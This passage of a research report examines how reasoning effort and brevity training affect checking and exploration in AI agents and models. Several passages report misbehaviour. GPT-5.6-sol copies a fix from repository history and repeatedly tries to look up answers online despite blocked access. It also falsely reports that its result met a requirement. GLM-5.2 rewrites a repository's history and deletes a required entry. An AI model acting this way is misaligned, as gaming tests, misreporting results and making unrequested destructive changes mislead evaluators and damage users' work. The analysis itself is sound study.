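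The third row, which is more informative, shows that the model picked the next name in the chain only slightly more often than the 10.6% expected if it had chosen at random among names it knew. It did no better at high effort than at low. More reasoning made its existing search strategy less wasteful but did not lead it to a better one. These figures count only tool calls by one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which may have considered other strategies in its hidden reasoning without acting on them.

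### Looking up an existing answer

Higher effort can also lead an agent to avoid solving the problem. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's history sometimes contained the fix the agent was supposed to write. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* created a corrected version by removing this history and blocking most internet access, then ran GPT-5.6-sol on the same 44 tasks in both versions.

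| GPT-5.6-sol | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Read the existing repair, original version | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Solved the task, original version | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tried to find the answer online, corrected version | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task, corrected version | 59.1% | 59.1% |

In the original version, the model seemed to repair software better at higher effort. In the corrected version, where it could no longer read the repair, its success rate was the same at both effort settings. At the highest effort, it still tried to look up answers on about two thirds of the tasks, but the restrictions blocked every attempt.

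In one pair of runs, GPT-5.6-sol repaired the same fault in a library catalogue with reasoning switched off and at the highest effort. With reasoning off, it worked from the description and the code and took 15 model calls. At the highest effort, it started in the same way, but then found the existing repair in the software's history and copied it over its own work. It ran the tests that came with that repair and confirmed that its file matched the one in the repair exactly. Both runs passed, but the second took 27 calls and cost about five times as much.

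Under most definitions, the final comparison between the two files counts as verification, but it only confirms that the model copied the repair correctly. Comparisons like this can't explain the rise in checks in the labelled SWE-Bench Pro runs, because those runs came from the corrected version and this example came from the original.

If exploration means trying out a possible approach, looking up an answer is not exploration either. An agent that searches the history may open many files with only one idea, to find someone else's solution. Counting every search as exploration would show a large increase for GPT-5.6-sol that had little to do with considering alternatives.

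### What the extra checking did for results

All eight models made more checks at higher effort on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro tasks, at least on tasks whose outcome didn't change. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others. The table covers all 44 tasks and compares the lowest effort setting that includes reasoning with the highest setting tested.

| Model | Solved at lowest effort | Solved at highest effort |
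|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24 | 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 24 | 31 |
| Inkling | 11 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 21 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24 | 19 |

Five models solved more tasks, one solved the same number and two solved fewer. With 44 tasks and one run at each setting, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. More checking did not always come with better results. Where results improved, the checks may have helped, but so may anything else that changed with the effort setting.

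The counts of checks can't show whether additional checks turn failures into successes, because the researchers reported those counts only for tasks that a model passed at both settings or failed at both. They do show that an agent can check more without changing the outcome. It would be more useful to compare tasks that changed from failure to success, which the counts leave out, with tasks that remained failures.

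Individual runs show two ways checking can go wrong. On a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort checked the right requirement but got the wrong answer. It reported that its result met a numerical requirement, and the result then failed the task's test on that same requirement. The low-effort run passed. On another task, which was to clean up a software repository, GLM-5.2's maximum-effort run contained more checks than its lower-effort run, but only the lower-effort run passed. At maximum effort, the model also rewrote the repository's history and deleted an entry that the task's test required, and its checks apparently didn't cover this damage.

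*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports that raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate across the benchmarks from 69.7% to 78.4%. Raising it from high to maximum used another 0.8 million tokens without a measurable improvement. The next table shows where the additional tokens went.

| Outcome of the task at the higher setting | Low to high | High to maximum |
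|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 69% | 81% |
| Changed from failure to success | 27% | 12% |
| Changed from success to failure (the remainder) | 4% | 7% |

Tokens spent on tasks with the same outcome may still have been useful. The researchers judged that, on average, 66% of Kimi K3's reasoning at maximum effort was not removable waste, although the model wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning as at low effort. These figures cover all kinds of reasoning, so they don't separate the value of checks from that of looking things up or interpreting results.

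A reliable check from outside the model can help it use compute more efficiently. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* calculates what would happen if an agent started at its lowest effort and retried at its highest only when the task's own test rejected the first result. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, this would have raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest effort, and cost 17% less.

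Some of that gain comes from having a second attempt. On a separate set of software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 59.6% of the time with up to two attempts at low effort, 76.8% when the second attempt used the highest effort, and 79.9% with up to two attempts at the highest effort. The last policy cost considerably more. All three policies also require a test for correct results, which many users don't have.

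## What changes when a model is trained to reason briefly

Developers can also retrain a model to write shorter traces on every problem, with no limit or instruction in the prompt. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which lowers the reward for a solution as it gets longer. The penalty applies equally to every token, but models trained this way shorten some types of step more than others.

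### How a length penalty works

In a simple version, the reward for a solution is:

reward = c − λ × T

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. With λ = 0.00005, a correct solution of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9 and one of 6,000 tokens gets 0.7.

With a length penalty of λ per token, a step increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ times its length. If λ is 0.00005, a 200-token check incurs a penalty of 0.01, so it has to correct more than one answer in 100 to be worth including. A 200-token calculation incurs the same penalty, but without it the model may have no answer. Most checks confirm a result that was already right, so verification is an obvious thing to cut, especially on easy problems. Ideas that lead nowhere are expendable too, but a model can't identify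 them in advance, whereas it can skip verification by stopping once it has an answer.

Training, however, rewards whole solutions rather than individual steps. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all of them are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, so training favors the shorter ones regardless of which steps they omit. If only a few are correct, correctness affects the rewards much more than length does. The pressure to be brief is therefore greatest on problems the model can already solve, even without a method such as the Adaptive Length Penalty, which deliberately penalizes length more on those problems.

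### Three shortened models

Li and colleagues used ThinkARM to compare R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with three models trained to be brief: L1, ThinkPrune by Hou and colleagues (2025), and a model by Arora and Zanette (2025). The table gives the percentage of tokens in each step type. A growth exponent, calculated from the token counts, is above 1 if that step type shrank faster than the whole response.

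| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 9,897 | 2,437 | 4,054 | 5,312 |
| Verify | 11.4 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| Explore | 13.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| Analyze | 26.9 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 28.3 |
| Implement | 34.4 | 34.0 | 39.4 | 36.9 |
| Read and Answer | 8.0 | 17.9 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Plan and Monitor | 6.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Growth exponent, Verify | | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
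| Growth exponent, Explore | | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.66 |

The share of verification fell in all three models. The share of exploration fell in two of them but rose in L1. L1 still spent far fewer tokens on exploration than the original model (369 per response instead of 1,309), but its analysis, calculation and verification each shrank by an even larger proportion.

L1's exponents agree with the keyword counts for its own short and long solutions and for the Adaptive Length Penalty. Those counts also give exponents above 1 for verification and mostly below 1 for exploration. The agreement is reassuring because ThinkARM's labels come from a language model that reads each sentence in context, rather than from keyword matching.

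ThinkPrune shifted towards implementation, but L1's implementation share stayed flat, although Li and colleagues write that both models shifted. In L1, most of the share that analysis and verification lost went to restating the problem and stating the answer. These steps are hard to shorten because a problem takes about as many words to restate however long the solution is. If these two types are left out, implementation rises from 37.4% to 41.4% of L1's remaining tokens, and verification falls from 12.4% to 8.5%.

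The final write-up could also distort the shares, since ThinkARM labels it too and it may contain few checks. But the write-up could explain the whole drop in verification only if it took up about 1,100 tokens in both models, which is nearly half of L1's average response.

A more serious problem is that some of the difference between L1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B may come from earlier training. *SmartThinker* (He, Liu and Ling, 2025) reports that L1's developers started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

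### The missing loops

Li and colleagues also looked for short sequences of steps that the shortened models had lost, using the same mutual-information score as in their comparison of reasoning traces with final answers. For L1, analysis followed by verification and then more analysis scored highest (0.38). An invented example of this sequence is "This triangle must have a right angle. Checking the sides, 9 + 16 does equal 25. So the longest side is a diameter of the circle around it."

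In this loop the check comes in the middle of the argument, and the next inference builds on it. Losing such checks could matter more than losing a recheck of the final answer, because a mistake there can affect every later step.

Shorter traces contain fewer loops of any kind, which raises the score, but length alone doesn't seem to explain L1's result. A score of 0.38 would result if, for example, 97% of the original model's traces and 18% of L1's contained the loop. If L1 had kept the original model's style and written only a quarter as much, with the loops spread evenly through the text, about 58% of its traces would still contain one.

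Eight of L1's ten highest-scoring sequences include verification, and none includes exploration. All ten of ThinkPrune's include verification, though their scores are lower than L1's. In Arora and Zanette's model, the highest score is only 0.10, and the top three sequences all include exploration, the step type whose share fell most.

### ConPress: learning from the model's own short traces

In *ConPress*, Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) shortened traces without a length penalty. They had noticed that a model reasons more briefly about each question when the prompt contains several. Adding "1+1=?" after a problem cut the reasoning on that problem by 43% in one model and 49% in another.

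In one study, researchers gave models three questions at a time and kept the shortest correct trace for each question. They then trained each model to reproduce its own short traces when given a single question. After training, the traces had far fewer exploration and verification words per 100 words, but about as many planning words as before.

The choice of training traces may explain why exploration fell along with verification. In the shortest correct trace, the first idea probably worked, so the model trains on few examples of searching for alternatives or repairing mistakes. The result also depends on using keywords to identify step types, such as "what if" for exploration and "check" for verification.

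Training a model to reason briefly can reduce its checking without eliminating it. In one example, the original model is asked how many divisors 196 has and finds the correct answer, 9, with a formula. It then checks the answer by listing the divisors, listing them again in pairs, trying to divide by other numbers up to 13, and rebuilding the list from the prime factors. After training, the model uses the same formula and checks the answer by listing the divisors once.

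Deng and colleagues also measured how many reasoning tokens came before and after the first correct answer. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Problems | Tokens before the first correct answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7,791 → 5,480 (−30%) | 771 → 609 (−21%) |
| AMC | 2,812 → 2,074 (−26%) | 1,323 → 455 (−66%) |
| MATH500 | 1,681 → 1,038 (−38%) | 1,320 → 365 (−72%) |
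| GSM8K | 496 → 266 (−46%) | 374 → 178 (−52%) |

On the three easier sets, training cut the later text more than the earlier text, and much of the reduction came from text the model no longer needed to find the answer. On AIME, the hardest set, the earlier text shrank more, and most of the reduction came from the search for a solution. Deng and colleagues report that training consistently cut the later text more, but AIME is an exception.

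### ExpThink: fewer hesitation words

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a length penalty that adapts to each problem. During training, a program records the model's shortest correct solution to each problem so far. A correct solution earns the full reward of 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record, and 0.5 otherwise. A wrong solution earns nothing. The target for a problem therefore tightens only after the model has solved it more briefly.

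Bian and colleagues applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and counted how often nine hesitation words and phrases appeared, including "but", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". The total fell by 78.8%, and "wait" alone by 86%. They split traces into steps at blank lines, and the number of steps per trace fell by 63.1%, from 218.3 to 80.6. The trained model kept 21.2% of the hesitation words and 36.9% of the steps, so hesitation words per step fell by about 43% (0.212 / 0.369 = 0.57).

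This supports Bian and colleagues' conclusion that the model didn't shorten everything uniformly. It doesn't show which step types shrank, because the list mixes exploration, backtracking and plain hesitation.

### Was the missing reasoning needed?

Li and colleagues don't report accuracy for the shortened models, but other studies tested these methods. Each row in the next table averages several sets of problems, and the sets differ between studies, so accuracy can be compared only within a row. The figures from He and colleagues are for majority votes over 5 or 10 answers, and the others for single answers.

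| Model | Tested by | Change in tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, version with an upper limit | He and colleagues | −43% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Arora and Zanette, 1.5B | He and colleagues | −24% | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| ThinkPrune, 1.5B | Deng and colleagues | −46% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| ConPress, 1.5B | Deng and colleagues | −40% | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| ConPress, Qwen3-4B | Deng and colleagues | −49% | 87.1% | 86.5% |
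| ExpThink, 1.5B | Bian and colleagues | −66% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| ExpThink, Qwen3-8B | Bian and colleagues | −77% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

On average, models can use a third to three quarters fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. L1 is the clearest exception. It also lost the largest share of verification in ThinkARM's comparison, but with so few models, that could be a coincidence.

These averages probably favor the shortened models, because the tests cut off long responses. Bian and colleagues allowed at most 16,384 tokens and divided the MATH-500 problems into fifths by the length of the original model's responses. In the fifth with the longest responses, many of which had hit the limit, accuracy rose from 41% for the original model to 52% for the shortened one. In the next fifth, it fell from 87% to 80%.

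The rise among the longest responses is partly due to how the problems were sorted. If a run hit the limit by chance, it counted as a failure and also put the problem in the fifth with the longest responses, so a second run of the original model would probably have done better on those problems too.

The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, also suggest that the original model often failed to finish. Its accuracy was 16.0%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. After training, it scored 25.4%, a large improvement but hardly evidence of better scientific reasoning, since guessing would give about the same score.

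Varying the strength of the penalty gives a better idea of its cost. Bian and colleagues trained versions of the 1.5B model with different rewards for correct solutions that exceeded the target length:

| Reward for a correct but long solution | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
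| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| Original model | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |

The model trained with the default setting scores 7 points lower on AIME than the one trained with the milder penalty, although it appears to lose no accuracy compared with the original model. Training improved the model, but the stronger penalty removed most of that improvement on AIME. Two of the runs, with rewards of 0.3 and 0.7, continued from earlier checkpoints, so the versions differ in more than the penalty. When long correct solutions received no reward, the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong.

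When training removes too much reasoning, accuracy falls most on hard problems. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B after training on data that included examples with no reasoning. On AIME 2024, responses shrank from 7,961 tokens to 1,642, and accuracy fell from 76.6% to 43.3%. On grade-school problems, accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 90.3%, so testing on easy problems alone could have missed the larger loss.

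### Protecting reflective steps

SmartThinker, the method by He and colleagues, instead weakens the length penalty for steps that contribute a lot per token. It estimates each step's contribution by deleting the step and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer drops.

Reflective steps often score low on this measure because they are short and because a doubt such as "but is that allowed?" may not make the correct answer more likely until the model has acted on it. On hard problems, He and colleagues therefore raise the score of steps with markers such as "but" or "however".

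Without the safeguard, the model used far fewer of these markers. Adding the safeguard raised a 7B model's Pass@k, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 5 or 10 attempts, from 73.4% to 74.9%. The average response grew from 3,673 tokens to 3,861.

This is modest evidence that some reflection is worth keeping. The gain is an average over six sets of problems, two with only 30 problems each, and solving three more problems in those two sets would produce it. The marker list in He and colleagues' appendix also includes "so", "therefore" and "okay". If the safeguard used the whole list, it also protected many ordinary steps.

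### Training without reflection

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect. Removing reflective keywords such as "wait" and "but wait" from training traces lowered performance by 49.1% on average. This is a relative drop, so a model that would have scored 50% would score about 25%.

The experiment tests what training traces must contain for a model to learn to reason, which may differ from what the model must write once trained. Kang and colleagues likewise found that traces with more reflection were better training material, mostly because they improved the model's first answers. Removing the keywords may also have left traces that change direction without explanation, which could make them hard to learn from whether or not reflection itself is useful.

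Guha and colleagues also tried leaving out long traces while keeping the reflection in the shorter ones. The results suggested that reflection alone isn't enough, so length or the other steps in long traces must matter too.

### Why retraining is weaker evidence about budgets

Training a model to reason briefly changes its weights, whereas giving it a smaller budget does not. The training may also change the model's skill and style, which can alter the mix of steps independently of length.

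When Deng and colleagues put two test questions in one prompt, the original 7B model used 2,383 tokens on MATH500 and got 66.2% right. After ConPress training, it used 1,720 tokens on single questions and got 92.4% right. Some of the errors with two questions may come from mixed-up or badly formatted answers. Still, the trained model could answer accurately with a short trace, which the original model could not do reliably.

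A more skilled model makes fewer mistakes, so its share of self-correction would fall even if it checked its work as carefully as before. A change in style can directly affect how steps are labeled. ThinkARM's exploration label depends largely on words like "maybe", and a length penalty may train a model to drop them because they add tokens.

Running one model at two budgets avoids these problems, as in the comparison of L1's short and long solutions. In a study that came close to a fair control for retraining, He and colleagues used several methods to retrain the same starting checkpoint on the same data, but they compared accuracy and length and did not label the steps.

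Even with a perfect control, training for brevity would show only which steps a model drops when tokens are penalized. The model might not add the same steps back when given a larger budget. For example, it could drop its final rechecks under a penalty but use a larger budget to try another method.
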